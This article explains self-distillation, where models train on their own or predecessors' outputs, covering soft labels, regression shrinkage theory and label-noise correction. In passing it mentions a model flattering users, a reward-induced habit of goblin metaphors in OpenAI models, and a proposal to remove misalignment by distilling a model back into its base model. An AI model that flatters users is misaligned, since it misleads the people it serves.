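# Self-distillation: does training a model on its own outputs remove its errors or entrench them?

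## Self-distillation and the two kinds of error

Self-distillation is a machine-learning technique in which one model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model of the same design, usually an earlier version of itself. Developers can do this once or for many rounds, with each new model supplying the training targets for the next. The technique emerged in image recognition around 2018. Many variants are now used by developers of language models, which write text by predicting one word fragment (a "token") after another.

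A model trained on another model's outputs is often more accurate than the first model, even though those outputs contain mistakes it could copy. It can also be worse. The outcome depends a good deal on the type of error, and an explanation that works for factual mistakes may not cover quirks of behaviour, such as a habit of flattering the user.

### Teachers, students and labels

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and trained a small network, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher.

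An ordinary training set for image recognition pairs each picture with a hard label: one class has probability one and all the others have zero. A trained network, by contrast, gives some probability to every class, and the full list can serve as a soft label. Hinton and colleagues take the example of a picture of a BMW. A good network gives a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and those ratios record which things resemble which. Because such tiny probabilities hardly affect training, the researchers first soften the list. They compute the probability of class $i$ as

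$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score for the class and $T$ is a "temperature". The ordinary setting is $T=1$, and higher values shift probability towards the unlikely classes.

Soft labels carry a surprising amount of information. On a standard handwritten-digit test, a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 after ordinary training, but 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they adjusted one constant that controls how readily the network answers "3". The soft labels on other digits evidently held enough information about the shape of a 3 for the student to recognise it, and they could presumably pass on a teacher's mistakes about 3s in the same way.

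For a language model, the "class" is the next token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two ways to distill such a model. The student can match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position, or it can train on text the teacher has written. Each token in that text acts as a hard label, though many samples together still approximate the teacher's distribution. A label that comes from a model rather than from a person or a reliable check is called a pseudo-label.

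In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) used students as large as their teachers, which compression gives no reason to do. They trained a network to convergence, then trained an identical one, started from a different random seed, to match its outputs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one teacher had an error rate of 18.25%. A student trained on that teacher's outputs alone had an error rate of 16.95%, and one trained on both the outputs and the true labels had 17.68%. For the other three networks in that comparison, the student also beat its teacher, and by more without the labels.

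On CIFAR-10, however, an easier set with ten classes, some students did slightly worse than their teachers. Further generations brought uneven gains that levelled off after a few. The language models of the time improved only when their training still included the true text. Furlanello and colleagues suggest this is because the image teachers generally classified nearly every training picture correctly, whereas the language teachers were far from fitting their training text. If so, the students trained "without labels" on CIFAR-100 still got most of the label information through their teachers. The survey *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) adds that averaging the predictions of all the generations does no better than averaging those of an equal number of networks trained from scratch.

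The basic effect has held up. In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) found that the student surpassed even a highly accurate teacher in every case they tried. They also found cases that contradict the existing explanations of why the student does better.

### Design choices

Two schemes that both go by the name of self-distillation can differ in ways that decide what happens to an error.

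Self-distillation methods differ in the weights each round starts from, among other things. A round can start from the same initial weights every time (a fresh start) or from the weights the previous round produced (continued training). Born-again networks take fresh random weights every time. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh starts with continued training in experiments that give a model a behavioural tendency and then train successors on its outputs. With a fresh start, only the generated data pass from one generation to the next. With continued training, changes to the weights also carry over and remain unless later training undoes them.

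Schemes also differ in their inputs. Born-again students train on the same photographs as their teachers, with new labels. A language model can instead write new text for its successor, with only the prompts coming from outside. The teacher's output on the original inputs is constrained by the true labels it has already fitted, while new text has no true labels to constrain it.

Then there is the question of whether to keep the true labels. A common formula, which *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (2023) uses, weighs two losses against each other:

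$$(1-\xi)\,\ell(y, y_S) + \xi\,\ell(y_T, y_S)$$

Here $y$ is the given label, $y_T$ the teacher's output, $y_S$ the student's, and $\ell$ a measure of mismatch. The weight $\xi$ is called the "imitation parameter". At $\xi=1$ the student learns only from the teacher. If the given label is wrong, a low $\xi$ keeps training the student on that error.

Finally, a developer may filter the outputs before training on them. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used almost no filter. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, discarded only empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest, whether or not they were correct. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), the model judges its own solutions and trains only on those that pass. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes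 a stricter filter, in which each program must pass a check that runs it. Unlike a model's judgment of its own work, even one made in several stages, running the code is an outside check, meaning a signal about correctness that does not come from the model.

### Idiosyncratic errors and misconceptions

An idiosyncratic error is specific to one input, one sample or one training run. A misconception recurs across related inputs, samples or runs, so averaging over them does not remove it. The distinction is clear only once we specify whether we are averaging over inputs, samples or runs.

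A language model can answer the same yes-or-no question many times, with the majority deciding the final answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) shows that if each of $m$ answers is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, the majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2m\gamma^2}$. If the model is right 60% of the time, 201 answers bring that probability below 2%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same bound applies in reverse, so the majority of 201 answers is wrong more than 98% of the time, and taking more samples makes a wrong result even more likely.

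Another way to average is over training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examines networks that differ only in their random seed. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 can differ by more than a percentage point, but the paper argues that nearly all of this variation is noise from the limited size of the test set, because independent errors from run to run account for the spread. Averaging over runs should therefore help with errors that differ between runs. The finding doesn't cover errors common to all runs, since these add nothing to the spread.

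Errors overlap even between models from different developers or of different designs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus the one third expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models.

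The same error can therefore count as bias or variance, depending on what is averaged over. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split model errors into bias (the consistent part) and variance (the inconsistent part), and note that their usage differs from the textbook one. Textbook variance comes from retraining the model, whereas theirs comes from asking one fixed model repeatedly. Suppose one training run produces a model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia, while other runs produce models that get it right. The error is mostly variance by the textbook measure, but all bias by theirs.

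An error can also appear in every run of one model but in no other model. Something close to this happened at OpenAI, whose models, from GPT-5.1 on, often used goblins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to score answers with creature words higher. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and outputs containing it turned up in later training data. Because the cause was in OpenAI's training process, the habit would likely return if OpenAI repeated the run with another seed, but there is little reason to expect it in an unrelated model.

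In a committee of models from different developers, such an error is idiosyncratic, and the other members would outvote it. In self-distillation it is a misconception. A self-distilled student always averages over inputs to some degree, because the same weights serve all of them, and it averages over samples if the teacher supplies enough. It averages over runs only if several teachers contribute, and an ordinary chain has just one teacher per round. It never averages over model families. For self-distillation, "misconception" therefore has to cover every error that the particular chain of teachers repeats, including mistakes that look accidental from outside the chain.

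### Ten photographs

A small invented example shows both outcomes. A network is trained on ten photographs of death caps, a deadly mushroom, that are so alike that it cannot tell them apart. Seven are correctly labeled "poisonous" and three are wrongly labeled "edible". The network must give all ten the same probability $p$ of "poisonous". The usual training loss, $-(7\ln p + 3\ln(1-p))$, is smallest when $7/p = 3/(1-p)$, which gives $p=0.7$. The network's most likely answer is therefore "poisonous" for every photograph, which corrects the three wrong labels.

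With seven wrong labels, the same calculation gives $p=0.3$. The network wrongly answers "edible" for all ten photographs, including the three whose labels were right. A student trained on these answers as hard labels moves to $p=0$ and becomes certain of the wrong answer. With soft labels, it stays at 0.3.

Here the first network does all the averaging, so a student adds nothing. Real networks can partly memorise individual examples, so suppose instead that each output is 60% the photograph's own label and 40% the average label of the ten. Each student then blends its teacher's soft labels in the same proportions. The probability of "poisonous" changes as follows.

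| Labels in the set | Photograph's own label | Teacher | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong | right | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Three wrong | wrong | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Seven wrong | right | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Seven wrong | wrong | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The average of the ten stays fixed, while each round shrinks a photograph's distance from that average by the factor 0.6. After two rounds the minority has crossed one half, so accuracy rises from seven out of ten to ten in the set with three wrong labels and falls from three to none in the set with seven wrong. Swapping the words "edible" and "poisonous" turns one set into the other, so no rule that works only from the labels could correct the second set without ruining the first. Real classifiers behave in a broadly similar way. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial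 Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derive that self-distillation averages labels among inputs with strongly correlated features.

### Errors of value

Whether a death cap is poisonous has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model, but there is no such answer for how warm, cautious or flattering a model should be. Hägele and colleagues note that bias exists only relative to a target, and for open-ended safety questions they report how much the answers vary but not their bias.

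Errors can be judged against at least three targets. The most common is the developer's intent. OpenAI wanted playfulness, so the goblins it got were an error by this standard, though a harmless one. Another is the model's own considered judgement: a model may flatter a user in a quick reply but call that reply flattery when asked to assess it at length. The third is the model as it was before the quirk was trained in, which suits experiments because the researcher knows what was added. Roe and colleagues can compare a model with its state before seeding, but their formal measure of strengthening starts from the seeded model, so a trait that merely persists scores zero even though it is still an error by the standard of the original model.

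The choice of standard for judging errors affects what self-distillation could achieve. The model's considered judgement is already somewhere in the model, and training on its more careful outputs might bring it out. The original model's behaviour is available in the initial weights, if each round starts from them. The developer's intent may be in neither place, and where the model has misread that intent, training on another round of its own outputs cannot correct the mistake.

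### Two rival arguments

The hopeful view of self-distillation, which one may call the averaging argument, runs like this:

1. Quirks come from accidents, such as a bad label, an unlucky sample or the random seed of one run.
2. Accidents on different inputs are unrelated to each other.
3. A network fits all its targets with shared weights, so it learns what the targets have in common more readily than what is peculiar to each.
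4. The student therefore keeps the teacher's competence and loses some of its quirks, and further rounds remove more.

Against it stands the no-information argument:

1. The student's targets all come from the teacher.
2. The teacher's outputs hold no information about the world beyond what the teacher already had.
3. A misconception appears in those outputs just as a well-learned truth does, consistently and with confidence.
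4. Nothing in the training can therefore lead the student to drop the misconception and keep the truth.

*Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) tries to explain why students improve without receiving new information. By information theory, a student that depends on the facts only through its teacher's outputs cannot carry more information about those facts than the outputs do. Its accuracy can still improve. In the mushroom example, accuracy rose from seven to ten because the right answer was already in the majority and averaging recovered it. But without new information, the student cannot tell the two sets of mushrooms apart.

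Even that depends on its opening premise, which doesn't hold in many real schemes. It fails if the training data includes true labels, if an outside check is applied to the outputs, or if the teacher has read the solution before it answers. Restarting from the initial weights also weakens the premise, because those weights may hold something that the teacher has since lost. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* discusses a proposal of this kind from an AI safety organisation to distil a trained model back into its original base model, in the hope of transferring the capabilities without any misalignment. The student's inductive bias, its preference for some hypotheses before it sees the data, matters as well. A preference for simple patterns works against a misconception that is an irregular exception to a rule, but it entrenches the many popular misconceptions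 that are simpler than the truth.

The weakest part of the averaging argument is its starting assumption that errors are accidents, though some plainly are. Zhang and colleagues trained a programming model on its own unchecked solutions, and its score on a benchmark of programming problems rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They attribute the gain to places in a program where only one token is right but the model had still left some probability on wrong ones. Sampling that cuts off unlikely tokens, followed by training on the results, removes much of that probability. These are sampling errors, and the explanation gives no reason to think the same training would correct a model that has learned an algorithm incorrectly. *Self-Verified Distillation*, which also reports gains, warns that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

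So the dispute is largely about how many of a model's errors are accidents, and whether those accidents are unrelated to one another. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, for one kind of training, randomly reversing up to 30% of the correctness labels left the direction of a training update intact, while reversing the same share by a rule common to all the problems destroyed it.

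## Repeated smoothing in regression

In regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class, researchers can calculate exactly which errors survive a round of self-distillation. How much training shrinks an error depends on how the error varies across the training inputs. Some patterns shrink heavily and others hardly at all, and repeated rounds compound the difference.

### One direction at a time

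Mobahi and colleagues study a model that fits $K$ training points under regularization, a penalty on complicated functions. The penalty might, for example, measure how sharply the fitted curve bends, and a constant $c$ sets its strength. When $c$ is near zero, the model follows its labels closely, including their mistakes. Raising $c$ makes the curve flatter and simpler.

Any list of $K$ labels is a weighted sum of $K$ fixed patterns, the eigenvectors, which depend on the inputs and the type of penalty but not on the labels. Each pattern has a positive eigenvalue $d$, which is large if the model can produce the pattern with little penalty. A pattern with a large eigenvalue is a strong direction, and one with a small eigenvalue is a weak direction. For points along a line, strong directions are typically slow waves on which neighbouring points have similar values, while weak directions zigzag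 from one point to the next.

The patterns do not interact, so training in effect solves a separate small problem for each. If the labels contain an amount $z$ of some pattern, the fitted function contains the amount $a$ that minimises

$$(a-z)^2 + \frac{c}{d}\,a^2.$$

The first term is the squared error and the other is the penalty, which weighs more heavily where $d$ is small. Setting the derivative to zero gives

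$$a = \frac{d}{c+d}\,z.$$

If we use these fitted values as the next labels and keep $c$ the same, each round multiplies every component by its own factor $d/(c+d)$. After $t$ rounds, the student retains a share $\left(\frac{d}{c+d}\right)^t$ of the teacher's component. The shares below are for $c=1$ and three directions of very different strength.

| Eigenvalue $d$ | After round 1 | After round 3 | After round 10 |
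|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.08% | practically nothing |

Suppose the model uses the date to predict how far a garden's temperature is from the yearly average. If someone misreads the thermometer on one day in March, the error is a spike. A spike consists mostly of weak directions, so a few rounds nearly erase it. A real two-day cold snap has nearly the same shape, so it disappears too. But if the thermometer hangs in the sun and reads too high all summer, the error is a broad hump much like the seasonal cycle. It lies in a strong direction, so it outlasts nearly everything else.

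Within one direction, truth and error shrink by the same factor, so no number of rounds changes the ratio between them. This is the regression form of the no-information argument. Self-distillation can change the balance between directions, but that helps only if the truth lies mostly in strong directions and the errors mostly in weak ones. The choice of penalty rests on the assumption that they do. Averaging labels among similar examples, the counterpart in classification, rests on a similar assumption.

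### From overfitting to underfitting

The table also shows why a few rounds can help and many rounds hurt. By round 3 the weakest direction has gone, but the strongest has also lost a quarter of its size. By round 10 the strongest has lost more than half its size, and the later rounds had little noise left to remove. The fitted summers are too cool and the winters too warm, which statisticians call underfitting.

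Holding $c$ constant is a simplification. Mobahi and colleagues fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$ instead, and each round looks for the simplest function whose mean squared error on its current labels is at most $\varepsilon$. The value of $c$ then follows from the labels. As the labels shrink from round to round, an error of size $\varepsilon$ becomes a larger share of what remains, and $c$ has to rise to produce it. The paper brackets its value:

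$$\frac{d_{\min}\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}{\lVert y\rVert-\sqrt{K\varepsilon}} \;\le\; c \;\le\; \frac{d_{\max}\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}{\lVert y\rVert-\sqrt{K\varepsilon}}$$

Here $\lVert y\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared current labels, and $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. As $\lVert y\rVert$ falls towards $\sqrt{K\varepsilon}$, both denominators approach zero and $c$ grows without limit. Once it gets there, the function that is zero everywhere already meets the tolerance, and no function has a lower penalty. The model outputs zero from then on. (This is a different thing from "model collapse", the decline of generative models that train on their own samples.)

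If $c$ were constant, the components would keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, but a fixed tolerance guarantees collapse. Each non-zero fit has a mean squared error of exactly $\varepsilon$ on its labels and moves every component towards zero, so it lowers the sum of squared labels by at least $K\varepsilon$. If the labels start with a mean square of 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the output reaches zero within 25 fits.

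Mobahi and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of rounds before the collapse, $\left(\lVert y_0\rVert/\sqrt{K\varepsilon}-1\right)/\kappa$, where $y_0$ is the original list of labels and $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. For the same labels and the eigenvalues in the table, $\kappa$ is 100 and the bound is 0.04, so it does not guarantee even one round. The bound is useful only if the tolerance is tiny or the eigenvalues are close together.

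Their example is a sine wave sampled at 11 points with heavy noise. Self-distillation improved the fit at first, then flattened it too much, and after the third round the solution collapsed. They also self-distilled image classifiers for many rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while test accuracy rose and then declined. They believe theirs was the first report of that decline. The theory applies to neural networks only insofar as very wide ones behave like this type of regression, so the matching pattern is good evidence, but not proof, that the networks declined for the same reason.

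Repeated rounds separate the directions further than any single fit can, even one with a higher penalty. However high $c$ is, one fit never favours the direction with $d=10$ over the one with $d=1$ by more than ten to one. A teacher and three rounds of students at $c=1$ already favour it by 10.9 to one, and further rounds keep raising the ratio. Mobahi and colleagues also checked this on networks. They trained new ones from scratch, stopped each when it reached the training loss of a self-distilled network, and found that the two methods gave different test accuracy.

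### Keeping the original labels

All of this assumes that the student trains only on its teacher's outputs. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, extend the analysis to students that also train on the original labels. The student's target is $(1-\xi)$ times the original label plus $\xi$ times the teacher's output, where $\xi$ is the imitation parameter. If $\xi$ is constant and $0 \le \xi < 1$, endless rounds lead to a single fit to the original labels with the penalty raised from $c$ to $c/(1-\xi)$, rather than to zero.

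With $c=1$ and $\xi=0.75$, for example, the penalty in the limit is 4. The three directions in the table then keep 71%, 20% and 2.4% of the original labels' components, however long the chain. The original labels stop these components from shrinking further, but they preserve a strong direction just as much when it is mislabeled as when it is correct. One ordinary fit with a different penalty can achieve the same result as infinitely many rounds of this type.

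Borup and Andersen therefore let the weight vary and derive the value that minimises held-out error at each round. In their version of the noisy sine wave, the first student trained with the best weight got nearly all the benefit, and later rounds barely changed the curve.

### The best weight and its sign

How the best weight depends on noise is easiest to see in a single direction. Suppose the original label contains a true component whose square is $S$, plus random noise with an average square of $N$. Let $c=d=1$, so that every fit halves its target. The teacher then outputs half of the label, and the student outputs a fraction $(2-\xi)/4$ of it. The expected squared error is smallest when that fraction equals $S/(S+N)$, which gives

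$$\xi^* = \frac{2(N-S)}{N+S}.$$

For $S=1$, the table compares the teacher with two students, one that learns from the teacher alone ($\xi=1$) and one that uses the best weight.

| Noise $N$ | Best weight $\xi^*$ | Teacher's error | Error at $\xi=1$ | Error at $\xi^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 0.90 |

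The conventional range for $\xi$, from 0 to 1, covers only cases where the noise is one to three times as large as the truth.

*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, by Das and Sanghavi, analyzes weights above 1 in regression. It splits the error into variance, which comes from noise in the labels, and bias, which comes from shrinking the truth. As $\xi$ rises from 0 to 1, the variance falls and the bias grows. The best balance moves to higher $\xi$ as the noise increases, and at high noise it lies above 1. The original label then has a negative weight, which Das and Sanghavi call "anti-learning". In the last row of the table, the target is 1.6 times the teacher's output minus 0.6 times the label. Subtracting the label here shrinks the component further than imitating the teacher alone would.

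Das and Sanghavi tested the advice on classifiers built on frozen image features, after corrupting 30% or 50% of the training labels. On several datasets, the best weight was above 1.

Negative weights come into play at the other end, where the teacher has too much regularization. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, prove a general rule for both ends. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, and it shrinks each direction by the factor derived above. Let $R(c)$ be the teacher's expected squared error on new data, and $D(c)$ the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student that learns from the teacher alone. Then

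$$\xi^* = -\frac{c}{2}\,\frac{R'(c)}{D(c)},$$

and the student with this weight has an expected squared error of

$$R(c)-\frac{c^2}{4}\,\frac{R'(c)^2}{D(c)}.$$

The slope $R'(c)$ appears because imitation acts much like a small increase in the penalty. If the teacher keeps a share $s=d/(c+d)$ of a component, a student trained only on the teacher's outputs keeps $s^2$. The difference, $s-s^2$, equals $cd/(c+d)^2$, which is $c$ times the rate at which $s$ falls as $c$ rises. If a higher penalty would have reduced the teacher's error, some imitation helps and $\xi^*$ is positive. If a lower penalty would have been better, $\xi^*$ is negative and the student trains on targets that push it away from its teacher. In the noiseless row of the table, the target is three times the label minus twice the teacher's output, and the student's fit halves this target, which recovers the truth exactly.

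So the student strictly outperforms its teacher at every penalty where the slope is not zero, provided the two make different predictions. The theorem needs almost no assumptions about the data, and it holds even when the test data come from a different distribution. It is this general because a weight of zero reproduces the teacher, so the best weight cannot do worse, and a non-zero slope means that some small non-zero weight must do better.

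The guarantee depends on the original labels and a well-tuned weight. The right weight depends on $R$, which nobody knows in advance. Dang and colleagues estimate the weight from the training data with generalized cross-validation, a method that corrects the training error for how flexibly the model fits. This avoids a search over many candidate weights, but it still compares predictions with the original labels. Those labels therefore give the student an outside check, since they enter both its target and the choice of weight.

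A student that beats a badly tuned teacher may not beat a well-tuned one. At the teacher's best penalty, the slope is zero and self-distillation adds nothing. A student can still beat the best teacher by using a different penalty, and Dang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this, based on the curvature of $R$. Two of their four datasets, on blog comments and air quality, met the condition and showed such a gain. The other two, a crime dataset and a set of CIFAR-10 image features, did not meet it and showed no gain. Das and Sanghavi had earlier proved that a gain over the best-tuned teacher is possible if the truth is larger in stronger directions and the noise is high enough, and that for some problems no level of noise produces a gain.

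### Several rounds with tuned weights

In the single-direction example, a teacher with the right penalty would already have kept the ideal share, $S/(S+N)$. With many directions, the problem is harder because each has its own ideal share, and ridge regression has only one penalty to set them all. Extra rounds of distillation add more weights to adjust.

Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, show that if the data have $r$ directions of distinct strength, $r$ rounds with suitable weights can match every ideal share at once. More rounds never hurt here if the developer tunes all the weights together, because a longer chain can always reproduce a shorter one. This is consistent with the collapse that Mobahi and colleagues found, because their students are never trained on the original labels again. Dang and colleagues found that two rounds can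 do worse than one when each round mixes the original labels with the newest model's outputs and the developer tunes one round at a time.

For one family of problems, Pareek and colleagues prove that $r$ rounds of self-distillation reduce the excess error (the part beyond unavoidable noise) by a factor of about $r$ compared with the best ridge regression. They prove a gap of the same order over a single round, but with a constant of roughly 1/500, so that bound guarantees an improvement only with more than about 500 directions. The family also meets a demanding condition, that the whole true signal lies in one direction. If the signal is equally large in all directions, or if all directions are equally strong, no number of rounds beats a well-tuned ridge regression.

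Results on real data were mixed. On the air-quality dataset, the best ridge regression had a mean squared error of 2.01, which fell to 1.99 after one round of self-distillation and 1.06 after two. On a dataset of household energy use, self-distillation gave no improvement. In the air-quality experiment, the weight on the previous model's predictions was −0.9 in the first round and −16.2 in the second. The final student therefore trained on 17.2 times the original labels minus 16.2 times its predecessor's predictions, so imitation hardly explains the improvement. Pareek and colleagues chose these weights with a separate validation set, which again brings in correct answers from outside.

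Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur (2026), in *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, also let the penalty change between rounds. They consider every method that scales each direction by a factor depending only on its eigenvalue, which includes ridge regression. Suppose the inputs vary equally in all directions except $s$, each of which has a different amount of extra variation. Then $s$ rounds of self-distillation reach the lowest prediction error that any such method can achieve in the limit of large datasets, and fewer rounds do not. If no direction has extra variation, ordinary ridge regression is already optimal.

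Of the $s+1$ penalties that achieve this optimum, exactly $s$ are negative, so most fits in the chain reward large coefficients instead of discouraging them. Lecoiu and colleagues also prove that a chain with the same penalty in every round cannot reach the optimum when special directions exist. Their result is best read as showing that a chain of fits with enough adjustable settings can produce the ideal amount of shrinkage for every direction, with the original labels determining that amount.

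### Learning from the teacher alone

The guarantee no longer holds without the original labels. In the single-direction example, a student with $\xi=1$ beats its teacher only if the noise is more than five thirds as large as the truth. Below that level the student does worse, because the teacher has already shrunk the truth too much or nearly too much, and the student shrinks it again.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves a similar result for ridge regression with many equally strong directions. The student trains on new inputs labeled by the teacher and may use a different penalty. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the optimum, the student never does better than the teacher, whatever penalty it uses. If the teacher's penalty is too low, the student can do better by adding regularization. A student with more examples than coefficients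 improves on the teacher at any sufficiently small penalty. One with fewer examples than coefficients needs a penalty within a certain band, and for some problems no such band exists. Dang and colleagues saw the same pattern on real data, where students that learned only from over-regularized teachers could do worse than those teachers.

New inputs weaken the case for self-distillation even when the original labels remain available. Dang and colleagues' formula for the best weight and their proof of strict improvement both require the teacher and student to share the same inputs. In a simple setting with equally strong directions and as many new inputs as old ones, they prove that reusing the old inputs is at least as good as using new ones. A language model that trains only on new text it has written is therefore far from meeting the conditions of the 2026 theorem.

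A developer also cannot work out which way to correct from the teacher's outputs alone. In the single-direction example, the teacher produces the same output for a label that is all truth and an equally large label that is all noise, yet the best weight is −2 for the truth and 2 for the noise.

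## Voting among similar examples in classification

In regression, a round of self-distillation shrinks both truth and error, and too much shrinkage ruins the prediction. A classifier tolerates more shrinkage because it picks the class with the highest probability. If all the probabilities move towards the same value at the same rate, its answer does not change. However, self-distillation can change the ranking of the classes because the labels of similar examples influence one another, as in a vote.

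### Averaging within a class

Jeong and Chung study a classifier in which only the last layer, which turns features into class probabilities, is trained. The features are numerical descriptions of each image from an already trained network, and they are kept fixed. There are $K$ classes with $n$ training examples each, and some of the given labels are wrong. Students learn only from the previous model's outputs, and every model is trained with the same penalty $\lambda$ on large weights.

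For simplicity, the analysis assumes that two examples have correlation $\rho$ if they truly belong to the same class and a smaller positive correlation $\rho'$ if they do not. It also assumes that wrong labels leave the classes balanced, so each label still appears $n$ times. Finally, it replaces the exponential formula that turns scores into probabilities with a linear approximation, which is accurate when the scores are small.

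The output for training example $i$ after $t$ fits, where the teacher is $t=1$, is then

$$y_i^{(t)} = p^t\,e_i + (q^t-p^t)\,\bar e_i + (1-q^t)\,u.$$

Here $e_i$ is the example's own given label, $\bar e_i$ is the average given label of all examples in the same true class, and $u$ gives every class the probability $1/K$. The two constants are

$$p=\frac{1-\rho}{K^2n\lambda+1-\rho},\qquad q=\frac{1-\rho+n(\rho-\rho')}{K^2n\lambda+1-\rho+n(\rho-\rho')}.$$

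Both $p$ and $q$ lie between 0 and 1, and $q$ is larger because examples of the same class resemble each other more than they resemble examples of other classes. The influence of an example's own label therefore fades faster than its group's influence. If the features did not separate the classes at all, $p$ and $q$ would be equal and the group average would have no effect.

The formula groups examples by their true class, but the classifier is not given the true classes and can group examples only by their features. Its ability to correct labels therefore comes from what the feature network learned earlier, on other data. In the features that Jeong and Chung used for CIFAR-100, the average correlation was 0.54 within a class and 0.45 between classes, each with a spread of more than 0.1, so the real groups are much less clear-cut than those in the theory.

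Let $C_{kk}$ be the share of class $k$ that has the right label, and $C_{kk'}$ the share that has the wrong label $k'$. With unlimited data, the model after $t$ fits classifies everything correctly if

$$C_{kk} > C_{kk'} + \frac{1}{(q/p)^t-1}$$

for every class and every wrong label. The last term shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. With enough rounds, the right label needs no majority in its group and only has to be the most common one. If $g$ is its smallest lead over any wrong label, solving for $t$ gives

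$$t > \frac{\ln(1+1/g)}{\ln(q/p)}.$$

Jeong and Chung chose their penalty so that $q/p$ was about 2. At that ratio, a lead of 50 percentage points requires two fits (a teacher and one student), a lead of 10 points requires four, and a lead of one point requires seven.

### Rooks, crows and ravens

Suppose a classifier must distinguish rooks, crows and ravens, which look similar, and let $p=0.4$ and $q=0.8$. Of the rook photographs, 45% are labelled "rook", 35% "crow" and 20% "raven", and the other two classes have errors in a matching pattern. The table shows what happens to one rook photograph wrongly labelled "crow". Its last column gives the share of all rook photographs that the model classifies correctly.

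| Model | "Rook" | "Crow" | "Raven" | Rooks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 45% |
| Student 1 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 45% |
| Student 2 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Student 3 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 100% |
| Student 9 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 100% |

The model classifies rooks labeled "raven" correctly one round earlier than those labeled "crow", because "rook" leads "raven" by 25 points and "crow" by only 10. Accuracy can stay flat for a round and then jump, even though the probabilities change steadily.

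If 35% of the rooks instead have the label "rook" and 45% the label "crow", the arithmetic is the same with the two names exchanged. A correctly labeled rook starts at 0.61 for "rook" and 0.25 for "crow", and by the third student "crow" leads by 0.37 to 0.36. Accuracy on rooks is 35% for the teacher and the first two students, then falls to zero, so a developer who watched only the first two rounds would see no sign of the coming loss.

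The lead of "rook" over "crow" peaks at about two percentage points with the fifth student. With more rounds, the equal-probability term takes over and the lead shrinks, as the last row of the table shows. The right class always stays ahead in the formula, so the theorem predicts no loss of accuracy. In practice, a finite dataset or slightly imprecise training can easily reverse a lead of a fraction of a point. Jeong and Chung describe the end state as the model averaging labels over the whole dataset rather than within classes.

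In the theorem, "classifies everything correctly" refers only to the training set, which is treated as the entire population and in which every input has a given label, right or wrong. A new photograph has no label for the model to memorise. If it correlated equally with all the training photographs of its class, the same equations imply that the teacher would already give it their most common label, and distillation would have nothing to correct. The theorem is therefore about cleaning the labels of the training set. Distillation can still help with new photographs in practice, because they resemble some training examples more than others, and a mistake memorised for one example can affect the prediction for a new photograph that closely resembles it.

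### Random and structured label noise

Whether the right label stays the most common among similar examples depends more on how the errors are distributed among classes than on how many there are. In CIFAR-10, it stays the most common until 90% of labels are wrong if the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, but only until 50% if they all go to a single class.

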